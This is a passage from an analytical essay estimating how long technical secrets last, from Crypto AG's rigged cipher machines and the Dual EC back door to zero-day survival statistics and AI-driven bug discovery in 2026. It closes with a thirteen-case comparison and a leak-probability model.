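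The NSA went further in the 1960s, when electronics replaced gears. The new machines used shift registers, rows of cells that each hold a 1 or a 0. At every step the row moves one place to the left, the bit pushed out becomes part of the key, and the machine fills the empty cell with the sum of certain cells in the old row (with 1 + 1 = 0). The choice of cells determines how soon the register repeats. If a four-cell register starts as 0001 and the machine adds the two cells on the left, it runs through all 15 patterns other than 0000 before it repeats. If the machine adds all four cells, the register repeats after five steps. Real machines were far more complicated, but the NSA's Peter Jenks saw that a designer could make the output look random while it repeated often enough for NSA computers to break it. Jenks's colleagues designed the inner workings of Crypto's first electronic machine,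 the H-460.

Only one member of the new board, Sture Nyberg, knew who owned the company. His successors as chief executive also knew, as did Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who became scientific adviser around 1980 and introduced weakened designs agreed with the two agencies. The staff grew from about 180 to more than 250, and most of them sold or repaired the machines in good faith. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* reports that by 1977 the NSA could read about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and estimates that without Crypto it would have read 29 percent at most.

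### Why suspicion did not end it

Customers repeatedly found weaknesses in the machines. Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460 in 1976, Egypt about a teleprinter device in 1978, and the Argentine navy about the company's main product line in June 1979. Each time, the company apologised and supplied a stronger algorithm that the NSA could still break. The BND and CIA had agreed that any weakness must escape detection by the usual statistical tests and, if someone found it, look like a mistake. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina was sure that its equipment had exposed its communications to Britain. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably cracked an old voice scrambler, but that the main Crypto machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying them.

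They may have had few better choices. Suppose that a government puts the chance that its machines are rigged at p and the chance that a replacement would be just as bad at q. If being read costs it L and replacing everything costs it C, it should switch only when

(p − q) L > C.

With L = 100 and C = 20, a government that is 60 percent sure its machines are rigged should switch if it trusts the alternative (q = 0.1), but not if it thinks it is nearly as risky (q = 0.5). Real customers had reason to think q was high. Egypt eventually bought from the Austrian firm Mils Elektronik, which Crypto Museum says the BND also controlled. Omnisec, another Swiss company, sold weakened machines to the Swiss government itself. Iraq avoided this problem by insisting on machines made at home, and the Soviet Union and China had never been customers.

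Iran is the hardest case to explain. After a bombing in West Berlin in 1986, President Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the scheme, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. Miller treats the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him as a bargaining chip for an Iranian held in Switzerland, and the charges did not mention rigged machines. That would help explain why Iran resumed buying from Crypto almost at once.

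Bühler then told his story to the press, and in December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published evidence of the NSA's role. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but many governments kept using their machines. The BND, alarmed at the risk of exposure, had already sold its half to the CIA for about $17 million. The CIA kept the company going until 2018, by which time anyone could get strong encryption in a phone app. The full story came out in February 2020, 50 years after the purchase.

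Several other governments knew long before that and gained by keeping quiet. Miller found that at least Britain, Israel, Sweden and Switzerland either knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had cooperated on codebreaking in an alliance since the 1970s, and that its members exchanged details of Crypto's weakened machines. According to Crypto Museum, the Dutch navy taught the British how to read Argentina's messages during the Falklands War after the NSA had refused, although the CIA's internal history credits the Americans.

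Swiss intelligence learned the truth about Crypto AG in autumn 1993. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), successive heads of the service and no more than two other employees knew, and they used the weaknesses in its machines to read foreign messages themselves. They told neither their ministers nor the federal police, who spent 1994 and 1995 trying to find out who owned the company and gave up. No defence minister learned of it until August 2019. An agency that discovers someone else's secret capability may therefore help keep it secret if it benefits too.

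### The transistor and the diamond

Companies have less power than intelligence agencies to punish people who talk, and often more reason to announce what they have made. Bell Telephone Laboratories and the Swedish electrical company ASEA each had an invention that others were close to making, and they reached opposite decisions about whether to announce it.

On December 16, 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs pressed two gold contacts, very close together, onto germanium and found that a small signal at one controlled a larger one at the other. This was the first transistor, the switch and amplifier from which engineers later built computer chips. Bell Labs kept it secret for six and a half months while its lawyers drafted patents and its physicists worked out why it worked. Early in 1948 Ralph Bray, a Purdue University physicist studying the same material, told Brattain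 at a conference that he was considering adding a second contact. Brattain agreed that it might be a good experiment and walked away without telling him that Bell Labs had already done it.

Bell Labs announced the transistor on June 30, 1948, after showing it to the military, which did not ask to classify it. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists at a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, had got consistent results from a nearly identical device at about the same time, and they learned of Bell's only from the news. Both teams drew on wartime research into radar detectors, so they had similar materials and were working on the same problems. Secrecy would probably have gained Bell Labs very little more time, and announcing the transistor secured it the credit. Bell Labs later taught other companies how to make transistors for a licence fee of $25,000.

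In February 1953 a small ASEA team in Stockholm made tiny diamonds by squeezing carbon at more than 80,000 times atmospheric pressure and over 2,000 degrees Celsius. The company neither published nor patented the result, because it thought it had no serious competitor and wanted to make larger stones. Tracy Hall made diamonds at General Electric in the United States in December 1954, 22 months after the Swedes and without knowing about their work. When General Electric told the press in February 1955, ASEA said it had made diamonds first, but it had no publication to prove this and no patent to defend.

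ASEA kept its secret completely but lost the benefit. Rivals often keep their work secret too, so ASEA could only guess how far ahead it was. After Hall left General Electric in 1955, he could not use or discuss the press he had invented because the government had placed a secrecy order on the company's patent applications, so he designed a different one.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm on Long Island founded by the mathematician James Simons, has kept its trading method secret. Its Medallion fund, started in 1988, reportedly earned about 66 percent a year before fees over the next three decades, and about 39 percent after them. Competitors have known since the 1990s that Renaissance uses computers to find patterns in prices, and roughly how much it makes, but nobody is known to have matched its returns.

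The size of each advantage shows why the details matter so much. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the firm was right on about 50.75 percent of its trades. If every trade wins or loses one dollar, the average gain is 1.5 cents, and the typical fluctuation of a single trade is about a dollar. Over N trades the expected gain grows in proportion to N while the fluctuation grows only as √N, so the ratio of gain to luck is

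0.015 √N.

After 10,000 trades, the expected profit is 1.5 times its standard deviation, and a bad run could still wipe it out. After a million trades, it is 15 times the standard deviation, and a loss is practically impossible. But a rival who traded on the same patterns and moved prices against Renaissance by 1.5 cents on the dollar would remove the whole advantage.

Renaissance has about 300 employees, many of them scientists. They sign strict confidentiality agreements and can invest their own money in the fund, which Renaissance closed to new outside investors in 1993. Employees who leave give up a lot of money, and revealing the firm's methods would reduce the value of investments their colleagues and friends still hold. Two researchers left for a competitor, Millennium, in 2003. Renaissance sued, and the firms settled. In 2019 the journalist Gregory Zuckerman published a history based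 on interviews with people who had worked there, but it did not describe the methods in enough detail for anyone to copy them. The public can't tell how much of the lead comes from secret ideas and how much from better data and years of refinement.

| Case | First working result | Rivals aware | Rivals matched it | Public disclosure | Insiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft | December 1977 | By 1975 | About 2010 | 1980; F-117 in 1988 | Probably thousands | Owner announced it |
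| Crypto AG | 1970, under CIA and BND ownership | Suspicions from 1976 | Dutch navy by 1982 | Press 1995; documents 2020 | A handful in the company; unknown number in agencies | Insiders and leaked documents |
| Transistor | December 1947 | June 1948 | About June 1948 | June 1948 | Probably dozens | Owner announced it |
| Synthetic diamond | February 1953 | February 1955 | December 1954 | February 1955 | A small team and some managers | Rediscovery |
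| Medallion method | About 1990 | 1990s | None known | Results known; method still hidden | Up to about 300 | Has not ended |

### What wartime secrecy orders did

Hall's secrecy order belonged to a system that the US Patent Office had used widely during the Second World War. Between July 1940 and August 1945 it ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep silent. Anyone who disclosed such an invention risked losing the patent and, from 1941, two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. At the peak, the orders kept secret more than half of the new patents in the most affected fields, such as radar and cryptography. Because the orders covered so many inventions and nearly all ended on the same day, November 30, 1945, researchers can treat them as something close to an experiment.

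Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, traced 6,352 patents that had been under secrecy orders and 13,151 that officials had reviewed but left alone. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these almost two-thirds more often than ordinary patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore compared secret patents from different years with one another. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 was released within months. The 1945 patents were about 15 percent more likely to be cited by later inventors. Patents that officials had reviewed but left alone showed no such trend, which suggests that secrecy itself reduced later work building on the hidden inventions.

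Gross also checked whether the orders kept the inventions secret. He took new words from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in millions of digitised books. Before 1945, words from secret patents appeared no more often than words from open ones, but then their use jumped and stayed higher. Until about 1949, they were also less likely than words from open patents to appear in the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont. Thousands of inventors at many different firms seem to have kept quiet for up to five years.

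They faced the threat of prison, most of them supported the war, and they had a known end in sight, so the result may not apply to a company's employees in peacetime. Counting words in books also can't detect spies. In December 1944 Julius Rosenberg gave his Soviet contact a complete proximity fuse, a shell detonator triggered by radio waves, and this left no trace in print.

Patent secrecy did not end with the war. The government still had 5,792 secrecy orders in effect in 2018.

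### Secrets inside the organisation

The Patent Office was trying to keep inventions from the enemy, but people in secret organisations also hide work from their own managers. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) call this internal secrecy, as distinct from external secrecy towards the outside world, and argue that it helps agencies such as the CIA and DARPA try ideas that an open organisation would reject. In an invented example, a researcher and a manager both value a risky idea at 50 if it works. It has a one in ten chance of working, so a trial is worth 5 to each of them. Approving the trial openly would cause the manager political trouble worth 8, so the manager refuses. If the researcher runs it quietly, the researcher risks trouble worth 4 and the manager, who can plead ignorance, risks only 2, so both come out ahead. The manager is therefore better off not asking, even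 though asking would take no effort and both want the same thing.

The model accounts for successes such as the CORONA spy satellite and for projects such as MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. It also implies that the head of an organisation may not know about its most daring work in its early stages, so questioning the head would reveal little. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with a few historical cases rather than testing it on a large sample, and successes are easier to find than quiet failures.

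Westwick's account of stealth partly fits the model. Secrecy kept auditors, procurement officers and most of Congress away, and Lockheed got from contract to first flight in 20 months. But on the B-2, secrecy added perhaps 15 percent to the cost and put a barrier between the designers and the workers who built the aircraft. New employees drew salaries for weeks or months while they waited for clearance to start.

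### When to hide and when to reveal

A weapon nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but an enemy who knows about it can prepare. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study how states handle this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could potentially do the same job another way and when the enemy may not be able to counter the capability. A state with an alternative loses less if the revealed capability stops working, and it loses nothing if the enemy cannot counter it.

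The Pentagon announced stealth in 1980, when Soviet air defences had no ready counter to it, but hid the shape of the aircraft, which might have helped Soviet engineers find one. The CIA could never reveal that it had rigged Crypto AG's machines, because any customer could respond by buying a different machine. American officials did not choose when Moscow heard of stealth, however, since the trade press had already reported it. The 1980 announcement may have been partly a response to leaks, even if it looks in hindsight like a careful decision to reveal.

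When a capability is revealed, rivals may copy it as well as develop countermeasures. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this danger with Green and Long in *Correspondence*. For a company, copying is often the main danger. Renaissance has no reason to impress competitors, so it gains nothing by explaining itself. Bell Labs could show its invention and still earn from it, because it had filed for patents first. Most companies have to show customers something to be paid, as AI companies do when they release models, and can keep only the method secret.

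## Secret software flaws, 2002 to 2026

Crypto AG and the Medallion fund are single cases, and nobody can estimate a half-life from one secret. Software flaws are the only kind of technical secret for which researchers have hundreds of comparable, dated examples. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse the computer running it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Criminals, police forces and intelligence agencies buy zero-days and keep them secret, because a maker who learns of a flaw can issue a patch to fix it.

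### A private stock of 207 exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, uses the records of a private group that writes exploits. The study calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its stock of exploits is a rough stand-in for an intelligence agency's.

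The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Analysts determined when BUSBY had found each flaw, then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases and mailing lists for signs that someone else had published it. They considered a flaw no longer secret once someone had described the bug publicly, even if that person had not realised it was a security problem.

| Status of the flaw in March 2016 | Exploits |
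|---|---|
| Still secret, in software its maker maintains | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that will never be repaired | 13 |
| Outsider found it; maker issued a patch or warning | 69 |
| Outsider described it in public; no patch or warning | 6 |
| BUSBY published it | 8 |
| Programmers removed it by chance while rewriting the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

A software rewrite can remove a secret flaw by chance, without anyone having discovered it. Bletchley Park similarly lost access to U-boat messages when the U-boats added a fourth rotor to their Enigma machines. Exploit writers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because of chance rewrites, but in BUSBY's records, discoveries by outsiders were more than three times as common.

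To estimate lifetimes, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or public because of an outsider. About half were still secret, so their full lifetimes were unknown. The Kaplan-Meier method counts each of these for as long as it was observed, and multiplies together the chances of staying secret past each time a flaw becomes public. Suppose that BUSBY holds five flaws. One becomes public after a year, the records of another stop at two years with the secret intact, and a third becomes public after three years. The chance of lasting beyond one year is 4/5. Three flaws are still under observation when the next one becomes public, and two outlast it, so the chance of lasting beyond three years is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent.

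A quarter of the real flaws were public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. Because so many flaws were still secret, Ablon and Bogart had to assume a constant hazard to calculate this average. That hazard is 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, which gives a half-life of 4.8 years, close to the 5.07 observed. At the same hazard, a quarter of the flaws would become public within two years, but a quarter were public within about a year and a half, so young flaws seem to be at slightly greater risk than old ones.

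Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last. Flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, lasted 6.5 years on average, and flaws in closed programs lasted 6.9. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Code rewrites removed two of them and the other seven became public, after about a year and a half on average. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but a seller is another person who knows the secret and whom the buyer does not control.

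The study's best-known figure is that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. At that rate every year, flaws would last about 17 years on average, but their average life was 6.9 years, which implies that about 13.5 percent become public each year. The 5.7 percent figure is the median of yearly percentages that varied widely, and the stockpile used to calculate it included flaws that code rewrites had removed and flaws of uncertain status. The 6.9-year survival estimate is a better guide to how long one flaw stays private, because it follows each flaw from its own starting date.

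All the data came from one group, which withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they were operationally sensitive. Most of these were probably still secret, so leaving them out makes lifetimes look a little shorter than they were. More seriously, the study measures when the public learned of a flaw, by which time a rival agency could have known about it for years. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of secret stockpiles worry most about rediscovery by such rivals. He adds that the rate of public rediscovery could also overstate this risk, because foreign agencies may search different software.

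Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, put their average shelf life much lower, at about one year, and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. He may deal in more closely watched software, but part of the gap could be right truncation, the bias from counting only secrets that have already ended. If a seller had found flaws at a steady rate for five years, and their true average life was 6.9 years, averaging only the flaws that had already become public would give about 1.5 years.

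### How often two people find the same bug

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris, a team at Harvard, used software makers' own bug records to count how often a second person independently reported a flaw that someone had already reported. They included only the more serious flaws.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
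| Android phone system, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. The first version, published in July 2017, counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically or that one person had submitted twice. It also included a thought experiment suggesting that rediscovered American government flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The team removed the thought experiment in October because nobody outside government knows what the government's stockpile contains.

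Herr and colleagues thought that rediscovery was more common than RAND's 5.7 percent suggested. Using RAND's survival estimate of 13.5 percent a year instead removes part of the disagreement, but the two studies also measured different events. In the RAND study, Ablon and Bogart began with flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep, and waited for the public to find them. Herr and colleagues began with flaws that someone had already reported, and looked for a second report before the maker published a fix. Once a fix is published, few people have any reason to report the flaw again.

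People who report bugs also tend to search the same popular programs, often with the same automatic tools, so they find the same easy flaws. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeat reports arrived within a month of the first. A constant rate of rediscovery would not produce such a burst. It suggests that many people soon find the easy flaws, while the hard ones, which professional exploit writers want, last for years.

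Bug records miss some rediscoveries too. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, sat unnoticed for years until Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

### Flame's unpublished attack

Three secrets from these years ended in different ways, which averages don't show. In May 2012 researchers found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East. It could pose as a genuine Microsoft update because its makers had forged a digital signature. The forgery relied on a weakness in MD5, a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Signatures based on fingerprints are safe only if nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint, a pair called a collision.

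Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped to show in 2008 that MD5 collisions could undermine the security of websites, and his attack became public in June 2009. When he examined Flame, he expected to find his own method, but according to CWI he found a completely new variant. eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* reported that he thought it reasonable to assume the variant had been in development before June 2009. In *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware*, Fillinger and Stevens (2016) worked out more of the method from the one surviving example, but the exact date when the variant's development began remained unknown.

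If Stevens was right, Flame's makers kept their variant secret for at least three years, until they exposed it by using it. Their lead in the underlying capability was much shorter, or may not have existed, because Stevens's team had produced the same kind of collision with a different method. Secrecy still helped them, since Microsoft had not removed MD5 from all its systems despite the public warnings. A capability known to be possible can remain useful as long as its targets don't know that somebody is using it against them.

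### The Dual EC standard

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an enemy who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, recommended four ways of generating them. One of these, Dual EC, was much slower than the others and had the NSA's backing. It relied on two constants whose origin nobody had properly explained.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, showed in a short conference talk that whoever chose the constants in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator could know a secret number that let them predict its output. They did not accuse anyone of doing this. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had already described the danger in a January 2005 patent filing.

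The suspicion had little effect for six years. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents that Edward Snowden had taken, reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and later withdrew it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software.

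Outsiders therefore knew about a year after NIST's recommendation that a back door was possible, but had to wait seven years for strong evidence that the NSA had built one. As with Crypto AG, suspicion alone did not persuade enough users to leave. Rivals also gained much less from rediscovery than Diffie and Hellman had, because knowing that a back door might exist did not give them the secret number. Calculating that number from the constants means solving a discrete logarithm problem, which is impractical at this size.

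A rival could still take over the back door by changing the constants. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that someone had tampered with its firewall code. Outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced one of Juniper's Dual EC constants in 2012.

### EternalBlue

The NSA also had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It used the exploit for more than five years, the *Washington Post* reported in May 2017. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

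On May 12 the WannaCry worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many users had not installed it. A software flaw can still cause damage after it stops being secret, because a patch protects only the machines that receive it.

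Rediscovery played no known part in EternalBlue's exposure. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release and found that outsiders had previously discovered and patched only one. They warned against treating this as a 20 percent rediscovery rate, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock of flaws the Shadow Brokers published.

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to obtain such tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group that other investigators had linked to China had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traces of an NSA attack. If so, the NSA's own use of the tools let a rival copy them, and the rival had a reason to keep quiet about it.

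Theft can also expose many secrets at once, so their chances of becoming public are not independent. If an agency holds three flaws in the same program, each with an independent 13.5 percent chance of becoming public in a given year, all three become public in the same year only about once in 400 years. A thief who copies the agency's files can expose all of them in one day. RAND's data contain no theft of BUSBY's stock, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

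### Are secrets getting shorter-lived?

Peter Swire gave three reasons in a 2015 Just Security article why the half-life of intelligence secrets should be falling. The first was computing. Anyone can now publish leaked files online without persuading a newspaper, whereas the *New York Times* held back a story about warrantless wiretaps from 2004 until December 2005. Cheap sensors and shared data also let outsiders combine clues, as amateur astronomers do to track spy satellites.

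His second reason was the outlook of technologists. Intelligence agencies increasingly rely on contractors who change jobs often, and some contractors list the names of classified programmes on their LinkedIn profiles. Swire served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden's leaks, and nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower. An executive at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 percent of its staff would call him one.

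Swire's third reason was that spying methods had changed. Cold War listening posts left no traces on the target's equipment, but breaking into a computer can set off an alarm. Targets now use the same phones and software as everyone else, so a leaker can argue that the public has a right to know. Communications also pass through young companies with no tradition of working with spies. Instagram, for example, had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

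These mechanisms are plausible, and Flame fits the third. But Swire argued from examples, and right truncation makes recent secrets look shorter-lived even if nothing has changed. Among secrets exposed by 2015, one from 2005 could have lasted ten years at most, while one from 1950 could have lasted 65.

RAND's records avoid this problem because they include flaws that were still secret, but they show no clear trend. Ablon and Bogart say in their summary that outsiders found flaws from after 2008 faster than earlier ones, but in their main analysis they say that several flaws from 2008 onwards stayed secret longer. The records cover 127 exploits over 14 years, so either pattern could be due to chance.

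Swire's argument is also mainly about the public. He noted that Cold War leaks went to the other side rather than to the general public, as happened with Ultra and Venona. The public could learn secrets much sooner without rivals learning them any sooner.

### What AI bug-finding changed in 2026

RAND's data end in March 2016, long before AI systems could find flaws in large numbers. By mid-November 2026, public records for the year listed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, so the number exploited probably also more than doubled, to about 1,400. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (*Microsoft Patches More Than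 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs on Security, October 2026).

In a simple model, a program contains F flaws that outsiders have not found, and they find n of these a year at random. A flaw that somebody is keeping secret then has a yearly hazard of discovery of about n/F. October's pace at Microsoft was more than 12 times that of any earlier year. If that pace continued and F stayed the same, RAND's hazard of 0.145 would rise to about 1.7 a year, and the half-life would fall from 4.8 years to about five months.

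That is probably too short for the flaws a skilled group would keep. Outsiders don't find flaws at random, and many of the extra ones may be minor or in new code. F also changes, because programmers add new flaws as they write and testers find old ones. But AI could make rediscovery more likely than the model implies. Herr and colleagues noted that a widely available tool makes it easier for separate groups to find the same flaw, and in 2026 attackers and defenders could run the same AI models on the same code. A sweep by one AI model could also expose several of an agency's flaws at once, as a theft would.

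A group may keep its ability to break into a system even if each flaw stays secret for less time, because it can look for new flaws to replace those it loses. AI makes that search easier too. Even before AI, BUSBY took a median of only 22 days to turn a flaw it had found into a working exploit. A group's lead then depends on whether it finds new flaws faster than others repair them, which is much harder for an outsider to observe than the exposure of a single flaw.

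Repair has been slower than discovery. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in a public ledger of those found by Anthropic's AI, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. The flaws came from a programme that gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Until the maintainers publish a fix, normally only they and the finder know the details of a flaw, but anyone else with a capable enough model may find it too.

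## Which factors predicted how long secrets lasted

Thirteen of the secrets from Enigma to EternalBlue have dates good enough to compare. The comparison excludes the Japanese naval code, which American analysts solved gradually, and Flame's forgery method, whose starting date is not publicly known.

### Thirteen cases side by side

The table below gives times in years from the first working result. Suspicion does not count as awareness, so the time to awareness for Crypto AG ends when the Dutch could read its machines, and for Dual EC when an intruder took over the back door in 2012. If a rival knew before the first working result, the time to awareness is zero. For Enigma, the awareness date is when the Soviet Union found out, and the matching date is when Poland gave its methods away. A plus sign marks a minimum, and a question mark after a group's size marks a guess.

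| Case | Rival aware | Rival matched | Public knew | Insiders | Outsiders trying | Visible in use | Large plant | Spy got in | Gain from announcing | Legal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | 10 | 6.6 | 42 | thousands | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Colossus | unknown | 2 | 31 | hundreds? | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Venona | 0 | n/a | 49 | hundreds? | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
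| Atomic bomb | 0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | thousands? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Public-key encryption | 9 | 3.4 | 24 | dozens? | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 20 | 16 | 20 | dozens? | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stealth aircraft | 0 | 32 | 3 | thousands? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Crypto AG | 12 | 12 | 25.5 | hundreds? | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
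| Transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | dozens? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Synthetic diamond | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | dozens? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Medallion fund | 1990s | 36+ | undated | hundreds | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Dual EC | 6 | 6 | 7 | dozens? | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| EternalBlue | 4.5+ | 4.5+ | 5+ | hundreds? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

"Outsiders trying" means that at least one outside group was working on the same problem when the owner solved it or soon after. A capability is visible in use if outsiders can see it or its results, as with an explosion or a fund's returns. An owner gains from announcing if it can expect deterrence, patents or sales as a result. "Legal penalties" refers to penalties under secrecy laws, not to the contracts that bind employees of Renaissance or IBM.

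The yes-or-no judgments and the medians are the author's own, and another reader of the same histories would make some of the judgments differently. Each cell gives the median number of years for cases with the factor, then for cases without it.

| Factor | Cases with it | Rival aware | Rival matched | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of insiders or more | 8 | 2.3 / 6 | 6.6 / 3.4 | 25.5 / 7 |
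| Outsiders trying | 9 | 4.5 / 3 | 4.1 / 16 | 14.5 / 13.5 |
| Visible in use | 6 | 0.5 / 9.5 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 2 / 25.5 |
| Large plant | 2 | 0 / 6 | 18 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 22 |
| Spy got in | 5 | 2.3 / 6 | 4.3 / 9 | 31 / 7 |
| Gain from announcing | 4 | 0.3 / 9 | 3 / 6.3 | 1.3 / 25 |
| Legal penalties | 9 | 5.3 / 2 | 5.3 / 8.9 | 24 / 2 |

Across all the dated cases, the median time was 4.5 years for a rival to learn of the secret, 5.3 years for a rival to match the capability, and 13.5 years for the public to find out. The 5.3 years happens to be close to the 5.07 years in which half of BUSBY's software flaws became public.

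### What went with each date

The median time for a rival to match a lead was about four years when outsiders were working on the same problem, and 16 years when they were not. The Medallion fund is the main exception, since many firms have tried to match its returns and none is known to have done so. Outside competition made almost no difference to when the public found out, because a rival can catch up without revealing who was first. ENIAC appeared two years after Colossus, for example, but Colossus stayed secret for another 29 years.

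How soon the public learned of a capability depended mostly on whether its owner stood to gain from announcing it. Where the owner did, the public knew after little more than a year, compared with 25 years elsewhere. Secrecy laws were also associated with longer public silence (24 years compared with two), but they did not visibly delay rivals, who matched the capability after 5.3 years where such laws applied and after 8.9 years where they did not. These laws bind insiders but have no power over outsiders such as a foreign codebreaker or a professor at Stanford.

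The awareness column is harder to interpret. Rivals learned almost at once of capabilities that the owner could gain by announcing, but in the two largest cases they did not learn from an announcement. The Soviets knew about the bomb and stealth before either one worked, from spies and the trade press. Both were big projects that grew out of open research and employed many contractors, which probably mattered more than any wish to publicize them. The figures for spying are even less reliable, because cases with undetected spies are counted as "no".

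In the row for insiders, secrets held by hundreds or thousands of people stayed out of the newspapers for a median of 25.5 years, compared with seven years for those held by dozens. This doesn't show that adding staff protects a secret, because the groups also differed in other ways. Most of the large groups were wartime services or intelligence agencies, whose members faced prison for leaking and mostly believed in the work, while two of the five small groups were companies with a product to sell.

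### How much thirteen cases can show

Whoever made these judgments knew how each case turned out, which is a serious weakness. Knowing that nobody found differential cryptanalysis for 16 years makes it easy to conclude that nobody was looking for it. The cases are also famous, and all the secrets but the Medallion fund's have come out. The sample therefore mostly omits secrets that are still hidden, and this right truncation shortens the durations in every column by an unknown amount.

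Of the 12 secrets with a date, the four whose owners could gain from announcing them were also the four that became public soonest. If the labels were assigned at random, this would happen one time in 495. The link between outside competitors and time to matching is weaker. A pattern at least as strong would appear in 16 of the 220 ways to choose the three cases without competitors, or about one time in 14. Seven factors and three dates give 21 comparisons, so one or two results of that strength should appear by luck alone. The first result would narrowly survive a correction for the number of comparisons, since 21 in 495 is about 4 percent.

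The cases are not independent. Eight of the 13 involve GCHQ, the NSA or their wartime predecessors, so the table partly reflects how two closely allied agencies behave. It offers tentative evidence about which factors deserve a closer look and whether a factor acts on rivals or on the public, but not a reliable estimate of the size of any effect.

### The Grimes leak model

Only one of the seven factors has a published formula. When the yearly chance of a leak is small, the hazard that Grimes assigned to a group of N insiders reduces the probability of exposure within t years to

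L = 1 − exp(−pNt),

where p is the chance that one insider gives the secret away in a year. To find p he took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. That gives a lower bound:

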